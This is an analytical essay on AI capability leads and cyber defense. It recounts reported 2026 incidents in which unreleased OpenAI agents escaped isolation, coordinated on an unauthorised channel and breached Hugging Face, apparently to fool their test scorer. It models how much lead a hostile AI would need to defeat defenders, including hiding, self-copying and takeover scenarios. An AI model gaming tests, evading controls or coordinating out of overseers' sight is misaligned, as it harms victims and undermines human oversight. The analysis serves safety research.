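Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. Judging by both estimates, a short lag can still mean a fairly large difference in ability. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

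The lag also varies with the task. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that lag had been six to ten months. Open models trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Scores on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so if they rose steadily, a seven-month lag would mean a gap of about 36 percentage points.

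These figures cover only part of the hospital's delay. They measure the time from the closed model's release to the appearance of an open model of equal ability, so they leave out internal testing beforehand and installation afterwards. They may also overstate the ability of open models if the people who train them focus on the kinds of question used in public tests.

A shorter lag for open models helps defenders against a rogue AI that runs on the newest closed model, because they have a free model only four months behind it. But it hurts them against criminals, who can download the same free model. As The Decoder reports, people can easily bypass the safeguards on open models, and AISI warns that the shorter delay gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

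The lead among closed models changes quickly. By Epoch AI's scores, GPT-5.2 narrowly passed Gemini 3 Pro after about three weeks, at the end of 2025. In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro passed Gemini 3.1 Pro after two weeks, and GPT-5.5 Pro passed GPT-5.4 Pro after seven. Most of these leads were one or two points, less than the uncertainty in the scores. A company that can buy from several developers will therefore rarely be far behind the best model on sale. This comparison excludes models that developers have finished but not released.

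### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an unreleased model attacked defenders who had only older tools. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, running them as agents with some safeguards switched off to see their full ability. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet, but some of them reached it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download.

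OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a channel OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

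Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the tests. According to OpenAI, the two models were about the same size, so the research model's persistence may have mattered more than any lead in test scores.

The next table gives the main warnings and what people did about them.

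| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know about the board |
| June 27 | OpenAI's security monitoring | The staff on call advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI's monitoring, after an internal service failed | Staff shut down the compromised service and made repairs; tests resumed on July 7 |
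| By July 13 | Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection | Its security team cut the agents' network access |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security monitoring | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them with the Hugging Face attack the next day |

Hugging Face was the first to stop the attack, although OpenAI had earlier warnings about its agents. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took 23 days from its first automatic alert to discover that its agents were probably responsible. By then, Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16, and the two companies had found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

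Weak tools don't seem to explain this delay. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. It also had a better guard that it wasn't using there, a second model that reviews risky actions in one of its products before the first model can carry them out. When OpenAI later ran this reviewer on records of the attack, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. In another test, the instructions and setup that OpenAI uses in its products made agents over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

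OpenAI ran these tests itself, on a case it already understood, and the outside investigators did not examine its safeguards. Even so, the tests suggest that a defender's lag depends on which tools are running where the attack happens, because even a company's excellent defensive tool gives no protection in a laboratory where nobody has switched it on.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company discovered the attack through a language model that sorts its security signals to separate real threats from everyday noise. But the company could have discovered it sooner. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of security produced signals during the attack, and nobody put them together in time. About 44% of the agents' 17,600 recorded actions took place on July 11, a Saturday. Hugging Face has since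 changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face then needed to work out what the agents had done. It first sent the records to leading commercial models, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models' filters couldn't distinguish somebody investigating an attack from somebody launching one, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

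CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time. By AISI's measurements, it was still four to seven months behind closed models. Although the company could pay for the best models on sale, the filters therefore left it with that lag, equal to 5 to 9 points at the index's usual pace, while the agents' own filters were off.

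An older model was good enough for this job, which is mildly encouraging for the relative view. But Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to study records after the attack, which is easier than stopping an attack while it happens. The agents were also unusually mild opponents. They were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The confirmed losses included five sets of answers to cybersecurity challenges, and the models and data that Hugging Face's customers use were unaffected. An AI seeking lasting control of Hugging Face's systems might have hidden better and done much more damage in the same two and a half days.

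The outside investigators had similar trouble with their tools. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, and about 1,300 records of individual agents, many of them millions of words long. OpenAI had locked away the research model after the incident, so the investigators couldn't question it and used GPT-5.6 Sol instead. Its filters interfered with the work until OpenAI lifted them. OpenAI also raised its usual limits on how much text the investigators could process, and they used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days.

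GPT-5.6 Sol made the investigation possible but was unreliable. One of its agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The agents often adopted the point of view of the AI they were studying, which made some deceptive behavior sound innocent. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, the investigators couldn't rule out that it was misleading them on purpose, though they saw no specific case of it. They believed a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human team could have read so much in six days.

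The attack on Hugging Face was over by July 13. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model gained administrator control over part of the company's own cloud systems. The model was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's planned next release. Wijk and colleagues add that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

### Arming defenders first

Developers can reply that the order of release is up to them. If a developer gives a new model to hospitals, banks and software companies before anyone else, those defenders can repair their systems before criminals have an equally good tool. Some developers already give defenders early access, with results that belong to the question of whether AI can close security holes faster than it exploits them. The idea can work only if defenders are ready before attackers catch up, so their head start is roughly

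early access + attackers' wait − defenders' preparation.

Suppose defenders get a closed model two months before its release and need five months to buy it and put it to use, so they are ready three months after release. If criminals have to wait eight months after release for an equally capable open model, which was about the middle of AISI's range in 2025, defenders have a five-month head start. If the wait is 5.5 months, the middle of the more recent range, the head start is two and a half months. If criminals can trick the closed model into helping them on the day of its release, defenders are ready three months too late. Hugging Face initially thought its attacker might be using a hosted model this way.

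Early access therefore most helps organisations that can use it quickly. A large software company may have engineers ready to start, while a small hospital may spend the whole two months on the contract. If the developer gives access only to large companies, it will mostly protect organisations that could already protect themselves, although their software updates will also carry repairs to some others. Including many more organisations would raise the chance that one leaks or misuses the model.

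Developers could shorten one delay fairly easily by approving defenders before an emergency. OpenAI lifted its filters for the outside investigators because it knew who they were and what they were doing. Hugging Face had no such exemption when it needed one. It advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own, tested and ready to run, before an attack begins. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns people not to assume their tools will work on real attack material.

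The smallest victims may not be able to do even this. One reader of Hugging Face's announcement asked whether an organisation with few computers could respond this way. Another answered that GLM-5.2 runs on four small AI machines, at a price they considered reasonable. A local model also keeps stolen passwords and patient records away from an outside company, but somebody has to maintain it, and on AISI's figures it will be several months behind the strongest AI.

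A release schedule can't protect against a model that is never released. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model that did most of the damage, so nobody outside the company could have had early access to it. For such models, developers can only make sure that good guards are already running when the first test starts. OpenAI has promised to monitor all its research systems, create a quick way to halt a whole class of tests, and regularly use its own models to attack its defenses. These guards will usually be older than the model they watch, so they will need either a task that favors them or a model whose lead is too small to matter.

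## How big a lead one AI needs against many weaker ones

Defenders with older tools are still safe if the strongest AI's lead is small enough, and how small it must be depends partly on how many defenders there are. Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that no human today could take over the world without other people's cooperation. But an AI could be much further ahead of its rivals than any person is, and it could run many copies of itself. People have tried to estimate the margin *m* from theories of combat, models of economic growth, and chess games between one champion and a crowd.

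### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, and M. Osipov, a Russian, independently wrote equations for how fast two armies destroy each other.

The simpler version, the *linear law*, describes lines of spearmen, where each soldier can fight only one enemy at a time and the larger side's spare soldiers wait their turn. An army's strength is its number of soldiers multiplied by the effectiveness of each one. An army with 10% of all the soldiers on the field is outnumbered nine to one, so its soldiers must be nine times as effective to break even.

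Soldiers with rifles don't have to wait. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers on each side, and *α* and *β* the rate at which one soldier on each side puts enemies out of action. Then

d*A*/d*t* = −*βB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*αA*.

These equations imply that *αA*² − *βB*² stays constant, because its rate of change is −2*αβAB* + 2*αβAB* = 0. If it starts above zero, side *B* runs out of soldiers first. This is the *square law*. With 10 soldiers against 90, the smaller side needs *α*/*β* to exceed 90²/10², or 81. Numbers count twice because a larger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more soldiers.

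Some analysts use an exponent of 1.5 for modern war, which would make the figure 27. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, judged from past battles that even the most talented general in Europe could hardly beat an enemy with twice his numbers. But Robert Helmbold, who analyzed battles since 1600, found that the ratio of forces predicted the winner poorly. The laws are therefore more useful for showing what the margin depends on than for calculating it.

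### Copying, secrecy and surprise

Suppose a hostile AI runs on 10 units of computing power while the defenders' AIs run on 90. The table shows how many times as effective per unit the hostile AI must be to match the defenders' AIs.

| Situation | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| All the defenders fight together | 9 | 81 |
| The AI disables half of them before they react | 4.5 | 20 |
| The AI seizes 10 of their units and runs copies of itself there | 4 | 16 |
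| The defenders fight in nine groups of 10, one after another | 9 | 9 |

In the last row, the AI has to overcome 10² nine times instead of 90² once. Defenders who can't combine their forces lose the whole advantage the square law gives to numbers. The second row is generous to the defenders, because Lanchester's equations assume gradual losses, while a surprise attack could be over before anyone responds.

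Secrecy can help an AI even more than surprise. The defenders may have 90 units, but most will be writing software or answering customers' questions. If only five are watching for attacks, the hostile AI outnumbers them two to one, and under the square law it could win even if its copies were just over a quarter as effective as the defenders' units.

An AI that can copy itself may also not need the 81-fold advantage in quality. Lanchester's model has separate terms for quality and numbers, but an AI can turn one into the other. If it learns to run on a ninth of the computing power, it can run as many copies on its 10 units as the defenders can on their 90, and so fight them on equal terms. The defenders could restore their advantage by using the same method, if they found out about it. Losing copies also matters less than losing soldiers, because either side can restart an AI from a backup.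 To defeat an AI permanently, defenders have to find every place where it can run.

The square law also assumes that each unit can hit only one enemy at a time, so it doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, for example. It also fails if all the defenders' machines share a security hole, since a single attack could then disable them all.

Missile battles between ships may be a better comparison for some computer attacks. In a model that Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published in 1995, each ship can intercept a certain number of missiles at once, and only the excess gets through. Suppose defenders can stop 90 simultaneous attacks. If an AI launches 80, none get through. If it launches 100, ten do, and if it launches 110, twenty do. Just above the defenders' limit, 10% more attacks can double the damage, so a slightly larger lead might matter a great deal.

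### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky thinks AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. In his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines the first AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do from a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running it. Using another researcher's estimates, he calculates that the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year.

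That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more machines, and could research how to run more copies on each machine. Karnofsky compares this to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet, which he says should worry us.

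At the start, working-age people would still outnumber the copies by ten or twenty to one. The argument therefore depends on the copies multiplying before people react, or on most people never joining the fight. Both seem plausible, because the copies could hide and few people know how to defend a computer network.

Karnofsky counts all the AIs together, as pessimists tend to do, because they might cooperate against humans. This is his reply to the objection that many companies and governments will have AI and so balance each other, and it is a good one if nearly all the AIs turn against humans. But if only one developer's model rebels, other developers can also run hundreds of millions of copies of their own models. A rebel with 10% of the computing power would be outnumbered by AIs of similar quality, and Lanchester's laws would favor the defenders.

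### Kasparov against the world

Lanchester's laws suit contests in which every unit adds some force, but in a contest of ideas, a thousand mediocre suggestions may be worth less than one good one.

In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each move by vote. Four teenage chess stars recommended moves, which the voters could discuss on a forum. Each pair of moves took two days. Anatoly Karpov, another champion, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters in 1996, but Kasparov later said he had never worked as hard on any other game.

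The crowd did much better this time largely because of Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, who was 15. She recorded every line of play people suggested and the replies that defeated it, so they didn't repeat each other's work. Stronger players, including grandmasters in St Petersburg, began sending her ideas. On move 10, the crowd played a move she had discovered that had never appeared in a recorded game. Voters then followed her recommendations on every move up to the 50th.

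Later computer analysis proved that the position after the crowd's 50th move was a draw with best play. On move 54, the crowd chose a losing move that Krush had recommended, although another adviser had suggested a move that would have held the draw. Coordination had made the crowd strong, but it had also exposed the crowd to one person's mistake. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

In 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked chess player, drew a game against more than 143,000 people with five coaches. According to TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, 35% of the crowd voted on move five for a blunder that would have cost them a piece, and the blunder lost the vote by only about 700 votes. Crowds don't reliably do this well, though. According to Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*, Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000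 players in 2024, and Carlsen beat a team from Norway in 2014.

These games suggest that many weaker players can nearly match a stronger one if they have a good way to pick their best ideas. The size of the crowd probably matters less than the quality of its best advisers, who in 1999 were much closer to Kasparov's level than the average voter was. This doesn't mean a crowd would hold out against an opponent much further ahead. People without computers would have little hope against a modern chess program, however many of them voted.

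The rules also helped the crowd. Both sides had the same number of pieces, made one move at a time, and had hours to reply. An AI could take thousands of actions at once, hide most of them, and act again before people had finished discussing the first. But the 1999 game was realistic in that Kasparov, as he later admitted, read the crowd's forum during the game. An AI inside a company's network might read its defenders' messages in the same way.

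### When a lead compounds

An AI that is too weak to beat its rivals today might win later if its lead keeps growing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead decisive if it provides "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In his account, the lead a project needs depends largely on how fast an AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If that takes days, the first project will probably finish before a rival starts, so a lead of a few months could be enough. If it takes years, several projects may be making that transition at the same time.

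Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same question to economies. Two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same ratio, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's would still be eight times as large in a century. But once AIs and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on making more workers, which increases its output further. Its growth rate would rise with its size, and the larger economy would pull away.

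For example, suppose each country's yearly growth rate is 10% times its current size. A leader of size 2 then starts out growing at 20% a year, and a rival of size 1 at 10%.

| Years passed | Leader's size | Rival's size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 4.9 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The formula gives the leader an infinite economy after five years, so real growth would have to slow before then. It also assumes that the two countries don't trade or copy each other. If the others trade among themselves, they behave like a single economy, and the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

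Defenders benefit from working together. A hostile AI with 10% of the world's computing power would fall further behind if the owners of the other 90% pooled their discoveries. But if nine rivals each had 10% and kept everything secret, an AI that gained slightly more computing power than each of them had could increase its lead over them all.

Forethought's main reason for doubting that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world is that countries that are behind can catch up cheaply by copying. It expects American AIs to tell workers in German factories how to build new kinds of robot, which would bring the technology to Germany. It concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only with a well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home.

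A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, apparently the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, argued that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so ideas wouldn't leak a hundred times faster if one country's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal. This seems right while people do the copying. Rivals with good AIs of their own might copy much faster, so whether leaks keep pace depends on how far behind those rivals already are.

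### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo made a related argument in 2019. He thought that since the industrial revolution, a country with technology thirty years ahead of its rivals' could probably have defeated them. If AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, so he concluded that one project might gain a decisive advantage even if AI developed gradually.

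In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later retracted a key step in his argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compares two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they speed up, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. In the table above, the leader's economy grows from twice the rival's size to 51 times its size, yet the rival reaches any given size exactly five years after the leader.

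If only a tenth of the leader's progress comes from its own discoveries and the rest comes from discoveries that everybody can use, its lead in time shrinks. Suppose a company has secrets that would take its rivals three years to discover, and then everyone's progress becomes ten times faster. The rivals would then discover those secrets in about four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need secrets worth thirty years of work at the old speed.

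A commenter asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas instead, and Kokotajlo replied "Maybe". If it does, faster progress alone would not bring a company closer to the lead it needs. A company that had a tenth of that lead before the speed-up would still have a tenth afterwards.

A critic of the 2019 essay also objected that the Germany of 1939, if moved back to 1910, would have lost the foreign trade its army depended on. Similarly, an AI whose technology is years ahead might need chips nobody will sell it.

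Kokotajlo still thought that one company could gain a decisive lead if it did about 30% of the relevant research when rapid progress began. Christiano agreed that a major country could get far enough ahead of others to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that the company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could take over the government through lobbying and trickery, perhaps after its AIs had taken over the company.

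Another commenter distinguished a broad lead across many abilities from a "tall" one in a single important ability. An AI might trail its rivals on average but still be far ahead in hacking or persuasion, where the margin may be smaller.

### How large the leads are now

The lead in time that Lanchester's figures imply depends on the speed of progress. If an AI's effectiveness doubles every six months and its rivals follow the same path, it would need a lead of 19 months to be nine times as effective as they are, and 38 months to be 81 times as effective. If effectiveness doubled every month, it would need leads of only about three and six months.

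In 2026, the best closed models were two to seven weeks apart, and open models lagged four months behind. At the slower pace, neither gap would make an AI close to nine times as effective as its rivals. At the faster pace, a seven-week lead would make it about three times as effective and a four-month lead sixteen times, so under the linear law, defenders who had only open models would be in danger. These figures are rough, because nobody can measure effectiveness in a real conflict and unreleased models may be further ahead.

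Much larger estimates come from people who expect AIs to improve their own software faster and faster. A commenter on Forethought's essay suggested that a six-month lead would then be equivalent to having about a million times more computing power, counting the better software. The commenter compared this with having a thousand times as many researchers, who think four times as fast and are also much smarter. With a lead that large, an AI could overcome the odds in every row of the Lanchester table. How safe today's short leads are therefore depends mainly on whether AIs can improve their software that quickly.

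A rival that matches the leader's model may still have fewer data centers to run it on. Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American research organisation, treats these gaps separately in a summary of his report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*. He models a leader and a follower that compete in AI capability, in putting AI to work, and in computing infrastructure. A cheap, efficient model can close the capability gap while the other two stay open. In Lanchester's terms, the follower would then have soldiers as good as the leader's but fewer of them. Sytsma finds three ways for a lead to become decisive, and runaway self-improvement is only one of them.

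### Destroying and protecting

The lead an AI needs also depends on what each side is trying to do. Suppose an AI faces ten separate defenders. If it has to beat all of them and has a 90% chance against each, it succeeds only 35% of the time. If it needs to beat only one, it succeeds 65% of the time even with a 10% chance against each. These figures assume the ten results are independent, which they wouldn't be if the defenders shared a flaw.

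An AI that wanted to rule the world would be closer to having to defeat every opponent, because any it left undefeated could strike back. One that only wanted to cause enormous harm, for example with an engineered disease, would be closer to having to get past just one. Adding defenders makes ruling the world harder, but it can make causing enormous harm easier if each defender guards something dangerous.

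An AI may also have something of its own to protect. Karnofsky expects a rebellious AI population to set up a headquarters where it can run safely, and to gain enough destructive power there that people hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Such an AI wouldn't need to be stronger than the rest of the world at first. It would only need to deter an attack while it grew and its opponents argued about whether it was really a threat.

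## Whether AI can close security holes faster than AI exploits them

An AI whose only goal is to cause enormous harm may need to get past just one defender, so defenders want to leave as few openings as possible. The best evidence on whether they can comes from computer security, because software companies publish many of the flaws they fix. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner never intended, such as hand over other people's files. Defenders and attackers now both use AI to search the same programs for vulnerabilities.

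### From finding a flaw to closing it

To close a hole, defenders have to find a possible flaw, confirm that it is real, repair the program, and install the repaired version on every machine that uses it. Attackers only have to find a flaw and work out how to use it, and then a single machine that still runs the old version may be enough.

AI has sped up finding security holes more than it has sped up the other steps in closing them. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had held back from general release, on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. According to IT Brew's *CSA warns IT pros to prepare for ‘flood of vulnerabilities’* (2026), the model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The table shows how far the open-source findings had progressed by late May, using figures from Help Net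 Security's *Anthropic* (2026) and Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model found | 23,019 |
| Those it rated as high or critical severity | 6,202 |
| Serious findings that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked findings that turned out to be real | about 1,590 |
| Serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to the projects | 530 |
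| Reported serious flaws that the projects had repaired | 75 |

The numbers drop once people take over the work. The scanning had begun only a few months earlier, and serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair, so more repairs were probably on the way. But some maintainers of open-source programs asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

The backlog then grew. By November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and 217 repairs, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells security data. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 of those findings but only 15 of the repairs since September. Dividing one total by the other would be misleading because, as Cornelißen notes in *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reports only some of its findings to the projects, and outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft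 repair in their own software. Some maintainers also repair flaws without announcing it. Still, 15 repairs in about two months seems low even if several times as many went unrecorded.

AI can also help confirm bugs, though less reliably. The trade magazine R&D World describes tests at Cloudflare, a company that runs and protects websites. Its security chief, Grant Bourzikas, warned that models asked for bugs will report some "whether the code has any or not". A single agent also covered only a fraction of a percent of a large program. Cloudflare got much better results by running about fifty agents at once, each looking for one kind of attack in one place. A different model, which couldn't report findings of its own, then tried to disprove each result. Mythos Preview also produced working demonstrations of many flaws, so people spent less time deciding whether they were real. Cloudflare found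 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its staff told Anthropic that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, was less impressed. The model found one confirmed, low-severity flaw in curl's 178,000 lines of code. Earlier AI tools had found more, and he called the model's launch a very successful marketing stunt. He may be right about the marketing, but his result could also mean that the earlier tools had left little to find. They had still missed some flaws, though. VulnCheck later counted 34 published reports to curl from a scanner that Anthropic runs, and curl's maintainers decided that 19 of them were not vulnerabilities.

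The best controlled test of AI repairs is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished in 2025. Teams built systems to automatically find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in software. According to DARPA, the systems in the final found 86% of the planted flaws and repaired 68% of those they found, up from 37% and 25% a year earlier. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives somewhat different totals of 54 flaws found and 43 repaired out of 70. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

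The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that twelve were in programs written in Java and six in C, an older language still used for operating systems. The systems produced repairs for eleven real flaws, but according to the slides, none of those were in C programs. Success on planted flaws may overstate what the systems could do for the most important software.

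The pace of repair seems to depend at least as much on who owns the code as on the AI, because even a good automatic repair has to satisfy whoever is responsible for the program. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) summarises a study by the security company Tuskira of Anthropic's reports to open-source projects over about nine weeks. Confirmed flaws arrived at about 25 a day, while maintainers recorded about one and a half repairs a day. The maintainers usually acknowledged a report within hours, so they weren't ignoring the problem. By contrast, Techzine reports that business customers used another Anthropic product to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. The flaws may not have been equally serious, but those customers presumably had paid staff and were changing their own code. Mozilla likewise found and repaired 271 flaws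 in one version of its Firefox browser.

AI has done least to help companies install repairs. Tuskira estimates that a repair typically reaches a company's working systems three to five months after the security hole is first privately reported. Companies often spend two to six weeks testing an ordinary update, and longer if it affects regulated products or computers built into other equipment. They need to test because a stricter check on a program's input, for example, might reject data that a customer sends every day. Bourzikas warns that teams that install updates faster than they can test them create worse bugs than they remove.

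Delays like these can do serious harm. In March 2017, Microsoft released a repair for a flaw in Windows, and two months later the WannaCry worm exploited that flaw and disrupted hospitals across England. A better method of finding or repairing the flaw would not have helped those hospitals, because the repair already existed and had not been installed.

### When more searching helps defenders

If AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, it isn't obvious which side gains. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides invest more, using a simple model of the search for *zero-days*, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't.

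Suppose a program contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defenders find *D*, each at random. A share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of all the flaws is still unknown to the defenders, so the attacker can expect to hold

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

zero-days. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 10 × 90/100 = 9. The two sides have mostly found different flaws, so the defenders' work has hardly helped them. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. More searching by both sides first helps the attacker and then, once each side has found more than half of the flaws, helps the defenders.

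Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar pattern in a model of armies defending a border. A small army leaves gaps where an attacker can concentrate its forces, but a large enough army can hold the whole line. They apply this to the Maginot Line, which Yudkowsky used to show that a defense may get only one real test. France never extended the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think doubling both sides' resources would plausibly have favored the French.

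Their model of software assumes that defenders close every flaw they find. The backlogs at open-source projects suggest otherwise, so it helps to add a term. Let *r* be the share of the flaws they find that defenders have actually repaired and installed everywhere. If both sides find *x* flaws, the attacker can then use

*x* × (*N* − *rx*)/*N*

of them. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws.

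| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if defenders close all they find | If they close 80% | If they close half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

In the last column, the attacker's total never falls. If defenders close half or less of the holes they find, more searching by both sides helps the attacker at every level of search. An organisation that can't install patches quickly should therefore expect better search tools to make it less safe, at least if attackers have them too. This result is worse for defenders than the original model's, and it is probably still too optimistic, since a published patch also shows attackers where to look.

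The model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AIs, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show is better for the defenders. Finally, the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, although programmers add them all the time.

The gain also depends on whether defenders invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which examines organisations slow to adopt new technology, notes that an attacker who spends something beats a defender who spends nothing, even if the technology favours defence. A small water company with one part-time technician may be close to this position.

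Another paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), doubts that asking which side the balance favors is very useful, because the aim is to push it towards defense either way. That is good advice for engineers, but someone deciding whether to build a more capable AI still needs to know roughly where the balance stands, because that affects how large a lead the AI would need.

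### What early access did for thirteen companies

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave large American organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used the project to measure what a better model does for defenders.

Mosk, an economist, compared the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms. None of the Chinese firms could get access, because Anthropic had already barred companies under Chinese control from all its models. He counted the vulnerabilities each firm disclosed from October 2025 to September 2026 and measured how much more the count rose at the Glasswing firms than at the Chinese firms after the Glasswing firms gained access. Comparing changes removes the effect of lasting differences between the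 groups, such as the much larger size of the American companies, but not the effect of anything else that changed for only one group at the same time.

The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms'. Before the launch, each had disclosed about 29 flaws a month, so this was roughly 36 more a month. Disclosures of the most damaging kinds of flaw rose by about 150%. When Mosk repeated the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

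He also checked whether the firms were just publishing flaws they already knew about. The typical delay between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests the flaws were newly discovered. The number of flaws that firms found themselves rose from about 4 a month to 32. The firms took no longer than before to repair flaws reported by an outside programme.

The 120% estimate partly reflects the choice of comparison group. Chinese firms had AI tools of their own, but weaker ones. Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms from other countries and estimated only about 40% more disclosures, with much less statistical certainty. This comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June, so it misses the months when the Glasswing firms' disclosures were highest. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both comparisons suggest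 an increase.

Disclosures matter only if they make attacks harder. Mosk checked this with two public lists of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' newly published flaws within a month. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. Both before and after the launch, the thirteen firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

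These two results are consistent because the share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall while the number they exploit stays the same. At 29 flaws each, thirteen firms publish 377 flaws a month, and 6.5 exploited flaws are 1.7% of that. If the firms published 800 and attackers still exploited 6.5, the share would be 0.8%. Mosk calls this dilution and describes the fall in the share as "suggestive rather than established". He can rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall. The comparison behind that finding also uses the 26 other firms, so it covers flaws published in only two months after the launch.

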